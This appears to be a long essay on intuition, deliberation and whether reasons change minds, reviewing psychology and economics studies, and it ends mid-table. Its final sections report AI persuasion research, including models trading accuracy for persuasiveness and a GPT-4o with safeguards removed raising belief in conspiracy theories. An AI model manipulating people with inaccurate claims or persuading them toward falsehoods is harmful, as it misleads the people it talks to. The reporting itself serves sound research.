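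In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and her colleagues combined 82 experiments on intuition and cooperation. The overall effect was small, and it depended entirely on six experiments in which people were told to rely on their emotions. A few time-pressure studies in which more people met the deadline have supported the hypothesis, but on balance time pressure has little reliable effect on cooperation. The model is still a clear account of how generous intuitions could arise, but there is no good evidence that people's intuitions did arise that way.

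### Putting fairness in the formula

Economists usually respond to the ultimatum game by changing the utility function. According to Henrich and his colleagues, this has been remarkably successful at explaining how students play. The best-known version, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, assumes that people dislike inequality. If a person gets x and her partner gets y, her utility is

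U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much she minds having less than her partner, and β how much she minds having more. If her α is 1 and her partner offers her 30% of the money, accepting is worth 0.3 − 1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = −0.1 to her and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects the offer. She would accept anything over a third. With an α of 0.5, she would accept anything over a quarter.

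This repair keeps the link between action and what is worth doing, and it makes testable predictions, some of which fail. To turn down 60% of the money, as some of the Au did with offers of this kind, a responder would need a β of more than 3, meaning that she minds each dollar of her lead more than three times as much as she values a dollar. A proposer who disliked being ahead that much would offer exactly half, but some Au proposers offered more.

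The formula also predicts that people in the dictator game will give nothing if β is below 0.5 and half if it is above 0.5. Almost everyone among the Orma, Hadza and Tsimane gave something, but their average gifts were well below half. A more complicated formula can produce gifts in between, but it would still not explain why the Au refuse generous offers.

Another approach is to add a penalty for breaking a local norm. This explains the Au's refusals more easily, because their norm requires them to refuse a large gift. But inferring the norm from the refusals would make the explanation circular, so a researcher has to measure it separately, for instance by asking other villagers beforehand what a decent person would do. Economists have done this with students, paying them to guess how others would rate each possible action.

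Even then, the formula takes the norm as given. *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition, not by social policing* examines how households that farm a plot together divide the crop. Of 31 divisions that villagers described, 20 gave each household an equal share. The paper concludes that people keep to the custom because they want to follow tradition. An economist can easily add that desire to a utility function, but it would support any tradition equally well, so it doesn't explain why this one divides the harvest by household rather than by the number of people to feed.

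### A doctor is good and strong

In *Deliberative and Affective Reasoning*, Hoey, Sheikhbahaee and MacKinnon (2019) doubt that adding terms for fairness or conformity to the utility function can cover all the situations people meet. Their model, BayesAct, combines decision theory with affect control theory, a sociological theory about shared feelings. They hope it will help artificial assistants interact well with people, for example those with dementia.

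Affect control theory starts from surveys in which people rate words for identities and actions on three scales: how good or bad, how powerful or weak, and how active or inactive something is. Each scale runs from −4.3 to 4.3. In a 2015 survey of 1,742 people in the United States, the average rating of "doctor" was 2.7 for goodness, 3.0 for power and 0.2 for activity. "Politician" averaged −0.9, 2.3 and 1.5, meaning that respondents rated politicians as slightly bad, powerful and active.

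An event can create an impression of a person that differs from their usual, shared rating. According to the theory, people act to keep the two close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor who comforts a patient leaves an impression of 2.5, 2.8 and 0.3, while one who insults a patient leaves an impression of −1.0, 2.0 and 0.5. The squared differences from a doctor's usual rating add up to 0.09 for comforting and 14.8 for insulting. The theory therefore predicts that doctors will comfort patients, and that an insult will shock people. It defines an emotion as the gap between the usual rating and the impression of the moment. If one doctor talks down to another, the second feels less powerful than a doctor should and shows exasperation, which prompts the first to make up with him.

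BayesAct adds uncertainty. People have only probable beliefs about who someone is and what is going on, and they update them as they learn more. They also calculate the consequences of their actions, as in the rationalist model. The less predictable a situation is, the more they rely on the shared feelings. When feelings and facts clash badly, they start to deliberate, and may decide that the man in the white coat isn't a doctor after all.

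This cleverly connects intuition, emotion and culture. It also avoids the main danger of the fairness formula, because the ratings come from a survey and not from the behaviour that the model has to explain. A researcher could use ratings from two countries to predict how people in each would respond to the same insult, and the prediction could be wrong. But BayesAct only partly repairs the rationalist model. In BayesAct, people act partly to bring about good outcomes and partly to keep the world in line with their feelings about it, and they can act on the second motive even when they gain nothing by it.

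Hoey and his colleagues offer an explanation of why people share such feelings. Nobody can predict in detail what everyone else in a large group will do, so a rough common guide makes life manageable, and facial expressions help to keep people's versions of it consistent. They suggest that the need for such a guide grew when our ancestors left the forest and had to live in close groups. This may explain why a society has shared ratings, but not why it has the particular ratings it does, since the same explanation would apply to a society that thought doctors wicked.

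The ratings also change over time. American surveys from different decades would probably give different figures for "divorcee" or "boss", and BayesAct could use either set to predict how people behaved at the time. It explains much less about how the ratings changed, or about the people who first decided that the feelings they had grown up with were unfair.

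## Do intuition and deliberation compute different things?

The six views differ widely on how much credit intuition deserves. On the first view, people usually have to deliberate to correct a quick answer that conflicts with logic or probability, so it makes sense to look for rationality in deliberation. But if people can also respond to logic and probability without deliberating, rationality can't be located in deliberation alone.

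Intuition and deliberation might produce different answers, or they might reach the same answers by different procedures. These possibilities are easy to confuse, and evidence about one is often of little use in judging the other.

### Two answers to one problem

People who solve reasoning problems correctly tend to take longer than people who don't. This fits the first view, but it doesn't show that the successful people thought of the wrong answer first. They may have been working out the right one from the start.

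In 2011, the psychologist Valerie Thompson and two colleagues introduced the two-response method to find out. A person is asked to give the first answer that comes to mind, then sees the problem again and can think for as long as she likes before giving a final answer. People rarely changed their answers, which suggested that those whose final answers were right had also been right at first. But some of them might have ignored the instruction and deliberated before their first answer.

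Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, made this much harder to do. In one kind of problem, a study includes 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and Person L, chosen at random, is funny. Is Person L more likely to be an accountant or a clown? The stereotype suggests a clown, but a clown is more likely only if being funny is more than 199 times as common among clowns as among accountants. In control problems, the numbers and the stereotype favoured the same answer.

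Bago and De Neys ran four experiments. They told people to answer quickly in the first, set a three-second deadline in the second, gave people something to memorise in the third, and combined the deadline with the memory task in the fourth. They chose the deadline by asking 52 other people simply to read the problems and click on any answer, which took just under three seconds on average. In all four experiments, people's first answers were often correct, and people gave those correct answers quickly and confidently.

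*Rise and fall of conflicting intuitions during reasoning* (Bago and De Neys, 2017), a follow-up with 149 people, shows how often this happened. People had three seconds to give their first answer while remembering a pattern of dots. Some saw the numbers of accountants and clowns after the description of Person L, and others saw them before. The table shows the number of each answer to problems in which the numbers and the stereotype conflicted.

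| | Numbers shown last | Numbers shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 54 | 47 |
| Wrong, then right | 30 | 11 |
| Right, then wrong | 6 | 29 |
| Wrong both times | 112 | 152 |
| Correct final answers that were correct from the start | 54 of 84 (64%) | 47 of 58 (81%) |

Most answers were wrong both times, so the stereotype was as tempting as the first view predicts. But when people ended up with the right answer, they had usually given it within three seconds. Deliberation didn't reliably help. It raised the success rate from 30% to 42% when the numbers came last, but lowered it from 32% to 24% when they came first.

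Each problem had only two answers, so some of the correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. The control problems give a rough idea of how many. When the numbers came last, about 7% of first answers to the control problems were wrong. If all of these were unlucky guesses, about as many guesses would have been lucky, so guessing would explain roughly 7 of the 30 percentage points. People may have guessed more often on the harder problems, but their confidence in the first experiments suggests that they weren't mostly guessing.

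Intelligence-test items are harder, and *Can we solve intelligence tests intuitively?* (Charbit, 2024) reports that only 12% of people consistently solved them at the first attempt, while 38% needed to deliberate and 50% got them wrong. The evidence on the bat-and-ball problem conflicts. Two-response studies find that people who solve it often do so immediately, but Meyer and Frederick found that time pressure sharply reduced the success rate. So people can solve some probability problems without deliberating, but not every problem that an educated adult can solve.

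### How does anyone know when to think?

The psychologist Wim De Neys has a more general objection to the first view. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), he rejects what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that when two answers compete, one of them is available only through deliberation. Exclusivity doesn't imply that intuition is always wrong, since everyone agrees that adults know intuitively that 9 is more than 1.

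De Neys argues that exclusivity makes it hard to explain why anyone starts deliberating. Suppose a person deliberates when her intuition conflicts with the answer that deliberation would give. To notice the conflict, she would already need that answer, so she would have to deliberate first. A brief, easy check would not help unless it could produce the right answer, and then the longer deliberation would be unnecessary. She could avoid the problem by always deliberating, but then she would lose the main advantage of intuition.

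He proposes instead that both answers can come to mind intuitively, with different strengths. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two competing intuitions, each between 0 and 1, the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

She deliberates when U rises above some threshold and stops when it falls below it again.

De Neys illustrates the competing intuitions with two trays of marbles. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. A person wins a prize if she draws a red marble. The small tray gives her a 10% chance and the large one 9%, but many people prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles. The table shows three people, with invented strengths for their competing intuitions. All three deliberate when U is above 0.7.

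| | Strength of "large tray" | Strength of "small tray" | U | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Picks the large tray at once |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Deliberates |
| Cara | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Picks the small tray at once |

Ben works out the two percentages, which might raise the strength of "small tray" to 0.95 and lower that of "large tray" to 0.4. His uncertainty would then fall to 0.45, and he would stop deliberating. He could instead have spent the time looking for a reason to choose the large tray. In De Neys's model, deliberation can suppress an intuition, produce a new answer or justify an old one, so it doesn't guarantee a better answer.

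The model also explains why people who choose wrongly often show signs of doubt. Ana's weaker intuition makes her a little less sure, but not enough for her to think again. In many studies, people who give the tempting answer take longer and feel less confident than they do on control problems, even when a deadline or a memory task gives them little chance to deliberate.

However, De Neys's argument against exclusivity is weaker than it looks, because in his own model deliberation can begin without a correct intuition. A person whose only intuition has a strength of 0.2 has an uncertainty of 0.8, so she will start to deliberate and may work out an answer that no intuition suggested. His argument is much stronger when the wrong intuition is strong, because a person with one strong intuition and no competing one has no reason to doubt it.

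The strengths of the intuitions also need to be measured independently of the answers they are meant to explain. Bago and De Neys had expected that showing the numbers last would strengthen the correct intuition and produce more correct answers at both stages, but it did so only for the final answers. They then proposed that intuitions grow and fade over time, and De Neys's model includes this idea. It is reasonable, but the model will fit almost any pattern if researchers can look at the answers before choosing how fast each intuition grows.

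### Logic or matching words?

Some striking evidence for logical intuitions comes from experiments that don't ask people about logic. People judge whether a conclusion is believable, how much they like it, or how bright the text looks. They tend to give higher ratings when the conclusion follows logically, as if they noticed this involuntarily.

Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, suggest that people are noticing whether terms match, which is simpler than noticing whether an argument is valid. In most valid arguments in these experiments, the conclusion repeats terms from the premises, while in the invalid ones it usually contradicts them. Someone who only checked for matching terms would therefore seem sensitive to logic. The four arguments below all have believable conclusions, but they separate matching from validity.

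| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? | Terms match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The tumour disappears. | The cancer is cured. | Yes | Yes |
| If the tumour disappears, the cancer progresses. The tumour disappears. | The cancer is cured. | No | No |
| If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. | The tumour disappeared. | No | Yes |
| If the tumour grows, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. | The tumour disappeared. | No | No |

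Inferring a vanished tumour from a cured cancer is invalid because the first premise doesn't rule out other ways of being cured. A person with logical intuitions should prefer the valid argument to the other three and have no preference among those three. In an earlier experiment by Ghasemi and other colleagues, people asked only about believability favoured arguments with matching terms, whether or not the arguments were valid.

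In *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, Kosourikhina and Handley (2025) apply a similar criticism to the signs of doubt. Consider the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." It is invalid but has a true conclusion, so researchers class it as a conflict between logic and belief. If people have logical intuitions, they should hesitate more over this argument than over "All flowers need water; humans need water; so humans are flowers," where there is no conflict because the argument is invalid and its conclusion is false.

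But if people intuitively think both conclusions follow, they will feel no conflict about the roses and a strong one about the humans. Kosourikhina and Handley cite a study of syllogisms in which this reversed pattern was the most common for invalid arguments of this type, while valid arguments mostly produced the usual pattern. They also report that the effect of logic on liking disappeared in experiments that controlled for surface features such as repetition. In other experiments, the effect depended on how much working memory people had free, which suggests that some of them were deliberating. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* had already urged researchers in 2014 to rule out other explanations of this kind.

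These criticisms mostly concern arguments in words, and the evidence from problems about numbers is somewhat better. In *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 45 people answered problems like the one about the clowns. On some problems, they were supposed to ignore the numbers and use only what they knew about the world, but the numbers still affected their estimates. A second experiment with 41 people found a smaller effect when the groups were closer in size, such as 700 and 300. However, people in the first experiment had no deadline or memory task and took six or seven seconds on average to answer, so they had time to deliberate.

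A person could answer the clown problem correctly and immediately without using probability, by choosing the group with the larger number next to it. A similar rule leads people to the wrong tray of marbles, but here it works. It would be a good heuristic in Gigerenzer's sense, since the larger group is usually the more probable answer when the description gives little information. Intuition can therefore agree with logic and probability fairly often without following their rules. The two-response experiments show this agreement, which refutes the claim that correct answers require deliberation, but they don't show that intuition and deliberation reach those answers in the same way.

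### One procedure at two speeds

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, compared the procedures more directly. They asked 128 people to choose the better of two shares in 60 different cases, using recommendations from four experts. They told 67 of them to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and the other 61 to reflect and take their time. In one case, the recommendations looked like this:

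| Expert's past accuracy | Share A | Share B |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | Good | Good |
| 87% | Good | Bad |
| 76% | Bad | Good |
| 60% | Bad | Good |

The expert who recommends both shares doesn't affect the choice. Tallying favours B by two experts to one, while take-the-best favours A. If the experts make their mistakes independently, A is the slightly better choice. The expert who prefers A has odds of 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7 to 1, of being right, while the two who prefer B have combined odds of 0.76/0.24 × 0.60/0.40, or about 4.8 to 1.

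Forst and Glöckner compared these rules and a weighted sum with a network model. In the network, each expert and each share has a level of activation. Experts strengthen the shares they recommend and weaken those they don't, the two shares suppress each other, and a favoured share strengthens the experts who recommended it. The levels change together until they settle, and the model predicts that the person will choose the share with the higher activation. When the evidence clearly favours one share, the network settles quickly and the difference in activation is large, so the model predicts a quick and confident decision.

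People told to reflect took longer than those who hurried (9.2 seconds on average against 5.6) and made the better choice more often (91% of the time against 87%). But nothing in their choices, times or confidence suggested that they had switched to a different procedure. The network fitted 59% of people best, the weighted sum 28%, and tallying or take-the-best only 13%, and these proportions did not differ reliably between the two groups. The network even predicted times and confidence more accurately for people who reflected than for those who hurried.

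This is good evidence that asking people to think harder doesn't always make them think differently, but weaker evidence that they have only one way of thinking. An average of 5.6 seconds leaves time for some deliberation, and no case was designed to tempt people into a wrong answer. A study of this size could also miss a modest shift between strategies. Forst and Glöckner accept that their results don't rule out a separate process that their instructions failed to trigger.

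### When correct intuitions appear

If correct intuitions come from practice, children should have fewer of them than adults. Laura Charbit and three colleagues tested this with the clown problem and similar problems. They gave more than 300 French pupils, aged about 12 or about 17, a three-second deadline and a memory task for the first answer. Petrova (2026) reports in *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school* that the older pupils gave more correct first answers and, unlike the younger ones, improved when they had time to think.

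Intelligence didn't predict success among the 12-year-olds. Among the 17-year-olds, the most intelligent were the most likely to correct a wrong first answer. In earlier studies of adults, the most intelligent people tended to be right immediately. We would expect this order if people first learn a principle, then apply it with effort, and finally apply it without thinking. That sequence would fit the second view, which treats some intuitions as stored results of earlier reasoning.

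It also counts somewhat against the idea that correct intuitions come only from noticing the larger number. A 12-year-old can already see that 995 is more than 5, so the older pupils seem to have learned that the number matters more than the stereotype. But the study compared different pupils at one time, and the two age groups differed in more than their practice with fractions. The researchers also had to drop the bat-and-ball problem because too few pupils of either age could solve it.

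### The man on the bridge

The psychologist Joshua Greene gave the best-known account of how intuition and deliberation might play different roles in moral judgement. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. Greene proposed that people refuse to push him because of a quick emotional response against harming someone, and that they need to deliberate to override this response and conclude that five lives outweigh one. If he is right, people who follow a moral rule in such cases often do so because they haven't deliberated enough to override their first response.

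The early evidence supported him. People who chose to sacrifice one person took longer and scored higher on reasoning tests, and memory tasks made that choice less common. Later evidence is mixed. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, report that the link between deliberation and weighing costs and benefits does not replicate consistently, and that the link between intuition and following rules is often small. De Neys reports that in studies using the two-response method, people who finally chose to save the greater number had typically made that choice immediately.

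The bridge case is also a poor test of Greene's claim. Pushing the man saves more people, but it is also the only choice that requires acting, so people who simply prefer not to act look as if they are following a rule. A quick preference for saving five people is not very surprising either, because it takes no effort to see that five is more than one. Cases where people had to work out the consequences would test the claim more fairly.

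Cheung and her colleagues developed a questionnaire that asks people how they reached a particular moral decision. People who said they had relied more on rules did not necessarily say they had relied less on consequences, and the same was true of intuition and deliberation. These are only self-reports, but they suggest that Greene's account combines two separate questions, what people consider and how they think about it, since a person can weigh consequences intuitively or apply a rule after long thought.

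A later version of the account is more precise about what each process computes. The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett linked moral rules to the stored values behind habits, and the weighing of consequences to planning. Pushing people has usually turned out badly, so the act acquires a low value, whatever it would achieve this time. Because habit and planning are different computations, researchers could tell them apart by changing the number of people saved. Judgements based on planning should change, while judgements based on a stored value should stay the same, as the woman's habit of going to the old bakery did after the news about the baker.

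### One process or two

A time limit alone cannot settle the question, because a defender of the first view can always say that someone who answered correctly under pressure had deliberated a little. De Neys admits that nobody has a threshold that separates the two kinds of thinking. A better test would use arguments like those about the tumour and ask each person for a quick answer and a considered one. The quick answers might depend only on whether the terms matched, and the considered ones only on whether the argument was valid. If so, a single process that ran for longer could not easily produce both, because more time spent matching terms would not reveal that an argument was invalid.

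To support the single-process view, researchers would fit one model to people's quick answers and use it to predict their considered answers, response times and confidence. They would have to specify in advance what extra time changes, such as how much evidence a person needs before answering, and use problems with tempting wrong answers. If the predictions held, researchers would not need a second process to explain the results on those problems. At present, two processes seem more likely when people solve unfamiliar problems step by step, and one seems more likely when they make familiar choices with all the information in view.

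If intuition and deliberation were a single process, that would help resource rationality the most. Its model of anchoring already describes one process that a person can stop early or late, so the only question would be whether she stops at a sensible time. The first view could keep its standard, since an argument's validity doesn't depend on how people recognise it. But it could no longer explain errors as failures to switch to a better kind of thinking, and training would have to improve the process itself.

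Gigerenzer opposes the first view, but a single-process account would help him less than that might suggest. If the single process resembles Forst and Glöckner's network, people can combine all the available information quickly and with little effort. Take-the-best might still predict well, but few people making such choices would be using it, at least when the information is already in front of them.

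If intuition and deliberation use a single process, that would support May's claim that quick moral verdicts can be a form of reasoning, because they would draw on the same considerations as slow ones. It would do less to answer Haidt, because a person who thinks for longer could use the same process either to weigh the case again or to look for a defence of her first verdict.

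## Do reasons change what people believe and do?

If people use extra thinking time only to defend their first verdict, a good argument against it should not change their minds. Conspiracy theories look like a hard case for anyone who expects arguments to work. Psychologists have often explained belief in them by a need to feel in control, certain or special, and a believer can treat any evidence against the conspiracy as part of it.

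### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that believers had never heard good enough counterarguments. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, summarised each theory in one sentence, and the believers rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Most of them then had a three-round written conversation, lasting about eight minutes, in which the model tried to refute their particular evidence. The rest discussed an unrelated topic with it, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

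In the first study, confidence fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% among the others. The researchers contacted them again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. In a larger second study, confidence fell by 19% and 3% respectively. Even people who called the theory extremely important to them became less confident, though by less.

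Those are the figures as first published. The journal *Science* later issued a warning about the paper, and Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises the problems. The researchers had not screened participants quite as the paper described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the researchers still report a drop of about 20% that lasts two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, so the finding doesn't depend on this dataset alone.

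Most believers still held their theory afterward. In the first study, only 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton said that the longings behind such beliefs remain, and compared a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry. He may be right about what attracts people to these theories. But if those longings also protected the belief from evidence, an eight-minute conversation about the evidence should not have weakened it for two months.

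### Taking the facts out

In conversation, an AI model gives people facts, but its replies are also polite and patient, treat their views seriously, and may seem neutral or very clever. Any of these qualities could have persuaded them.

*Just the facts*, a 2025 preprint by the same three researchers, varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people. The effect survived when the model stated that its goal was to change their minds, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the model tried to persuade people without giving any counterevidence. This is hard to explain if rapport was the main cause of the effect, because a model can be friendly without giving facts.

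Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, kept the facts the same while varying who appeared to present them. They told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, and made the model sound more human in some conversations. Neither change made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. The deception only partly worked, since 21% of the "expert" group suspected an AI and only 45% clearly wrote as though they had talked to a human, but excluding those who suspected an AI left the results much the same.

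The speaker can still matter. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who came to see a model as politically biased were harder to persuade and less willing to repeat the exercise. But it is reasonable to trust a biased source less, so this result doesn't count against the idea that people respond to reasons.

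Counterevidence may not be the only thing that weakens belief in a doubtful theory. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* reports that believers were less convinced after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory. The believers may have supplied the counterevidence themselves, since most people who hold a doubtful theory have probably heard objections to it. If so, the result is consistent with *Just the facts*.

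How people receive the facts also seems to matter. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought it was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A conversation with a language model reduced these beliefs more than the control conditions did, including a fact sheet about the shooting. A fact sheet can't address the particular detail that bothers a reader. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that conversation also weakened beliefs with much older ties to religious and ethnic prejudice.

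So evidence can change what people think about matters of fact, even when they care about the answer. Haidt could accept most of this, since his model allows one person's arguments to change another's mind. The finding is harder to reconcile with the claim that arguments work mainly by giving the listener new feelings, because the warm, fact-free version of the conversation had no effect.

### Meat on the receipt

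It is easier to change people's opinions about food than to change what they eat. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had good reason to doubt that moral arguments change what people eat. In a survey of American professors that he and Joshua Rust published in 2014, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of professors outside philosophy who had.

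A survey can't show an argument's effect, so Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran an experiment, published in 2020, with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. They assigned each student to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic in a small group for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

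The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they did not have to rely on what the students said they ate. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were mostly meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

The same team ran a second study in three more classes and published the results in 2021. All the students read James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism, and half also saw a film with footage from factory farms. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, but did not change in a comparison group that had not taken the lesson. The film had no detectable effect on opinions, though it may have had some effect on purchases. This study is weaker than the first because it had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the lesson, and the researchers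 had not assigned the comparison group at random.

Andrew Jalil and two colleagues found something similar with a single lecture on how meat affects the climate and health. Students who heard it bought less meat than those who didn't, and a follow-up found that the difference had lasted three years.

The studies of ethics classes don't isolate the effect of the argument. A student who spends an hour hearing her classmates criticise factory farming may order a vegetarian meal because she was convinced or because they can see what she orders. She may also eat meat at home, where the studies don't record it. Students in a philosophy class are also paying unusual attention. When Seth Green and two colleagues combined randomised trials of many ways to reduce meat consumption, the average effect was tiny, about 0.07 standard deviations. Moral instruction can change behaviour, but a change of seven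 percentage points seems to be near the most it usually achieves.

### Bias, or a different starting point?

The best-known evidence against all this comes from politics. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and three colleagues, about 1,100 Americans looked at the results of a made-up trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

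Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128). The cream can still look effective because 223 is the biggest number. Participants who were good with numbers were usually better at spotting that the cream's users had done worse. Other participants saw the same figures as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. In this version, Democrats and Republicans each did better when the right answer suited their side, and the gap was widest among the people who were best with numbers.

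Kahan took this as a sign that people use their reasoning ability to protect their group's beliefs. Later evidence has weakened the claim about ability. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans.

There is also a deeper problem. Democrats and Republicans want different things to be true, but they also start with different beliefs about what is true, and a person with no wishes at all would treat surprising evidence with more suspicion. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief, shows why:

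odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose a study of the death penalty is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study always gets the right answer, and a worthless one is right half the time. The study reports that the death penalty deters murder. If that is true, the chance of this report was 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it is false, the chance was 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The report should therefore triple anyone's odds that the death penalty deters murder.

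| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the death penalty deters murder, before | 80% | 20% |
| Thinks so after the report | 92% | 43% |
| Thinks the study is sound, before | 50% | 50% |
| Thinks so after the report | 62% | 29% |

The opponent decides that the study is probably worthless, and the supporter decides that it is probably sound. Both have followed the rule perfectly, even though they look like partisans. Haidt cites an experiment on the death penalty in which students found fault with whichever research they disagreed with. Those students may only have been following the same rule.

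However, the opponent in the table has also moved a long way towards the study's conclusion. If a second, similar study found no deterrence, both people would return to where they started. The real students said they had become more extreme after reading both sides. That doesn't follow from this example, though it can happen if people also disagree about other things, such as who funds the research. But the students were reporting their own change of mind, and later work has rarely found people moving against the evidence. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections of politicians' false claims about 52 issues on more than 10,000 people, and none of the corrections made people believe the false claim more. Alexander Coppock, in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), found that supporters and opponents of a policy usually move in the same direction, by similar amounts, when they read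 the same argument.

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to remove the effect of starting beliefs. He asked Americans factual questions about topics such as crime and immigration, and asked each person for a figure she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then received a message saying either that the true answer was higher than her figure or that it was lower. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always said the opposite of the truth, and she had to judge which.

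Each participant's own estimate implied that truthful and lying sources each had a 50% chance of saying "above". Under Bayes' rule, the message should therefore not have changed her view of whether the source was truthful. People nonetheless judged a source more truthful when the message favoured their party. Their starting beliefs can't explain this, so it is evidence of motivated reasoning. This is a bias in how people weigh evidence, but someone who gives unwelcome facts too little weight will still change her mind if she hears enough of them.

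### Winning on volume

AI models can supply many facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss a policy in writing with an AI model or a human trying to persuade them. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to research them, and competed for a £1,000 prize. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's agreement 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

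The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much they can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and his colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. AI persuasion also affected behaviour. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

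The evidence that reasons changed people's minds is mixed. People who got more information changed their minds more, and the AI's lead was a little smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue, as one would expect if the AI persuaded people partly by telling them things they didn't know. But after practice, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, and their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

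A long list of facts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an AI model can find thirty impressive facts for whichever side it has to defend. Listeners are then equally likely to hear thirty facts in favour of a policy whether it is good or bad. By Bayes' rule, the length of the list is not evidence either way, and listeners should change their view only in response to particular facts that would be surprising if the policy were bad. Most people can't work that out in a ten-minute chat, so they may assume a longer case is a stronger one.

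*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments, published by Hackenburg and others in 2025, with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. The number of facts in a model's answers affected how persuasive it was more than the model's size or how well it tailored its message to the person. The researchers also checked the facts and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When they told GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, the most persuasive instruction they tried, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

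People moved furthest in conversations where a large share of what they heard was wrong. This doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded them, because a model that makes more factual claims may run out of accurate ones. Someone who believes a false statistic from a source she has had no cause to distrust is still responding to what looks like a reason. She is responding badly only if a statistic she could see was irrelevant would have moved her just as far.

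### Sound arguments and fluent ones

In 1981, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a final exam. Students who thought the exam would affect them were persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones, and cared little who had made them. Students who thought it was ten years away paid more attention to whether the speaker was an expert. This is encouraging for the rationalist model, but the researchers had chosen the strong arguments by testing them on other students and keeping those that prompted favourable thoughts, so it is not very surprising that they also persuaded students in the experiment.

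In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closer to the comparison we need. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Another AI model rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for it | Average accuracy of claims (against / for) |
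|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.7 points | 79 / 70 |
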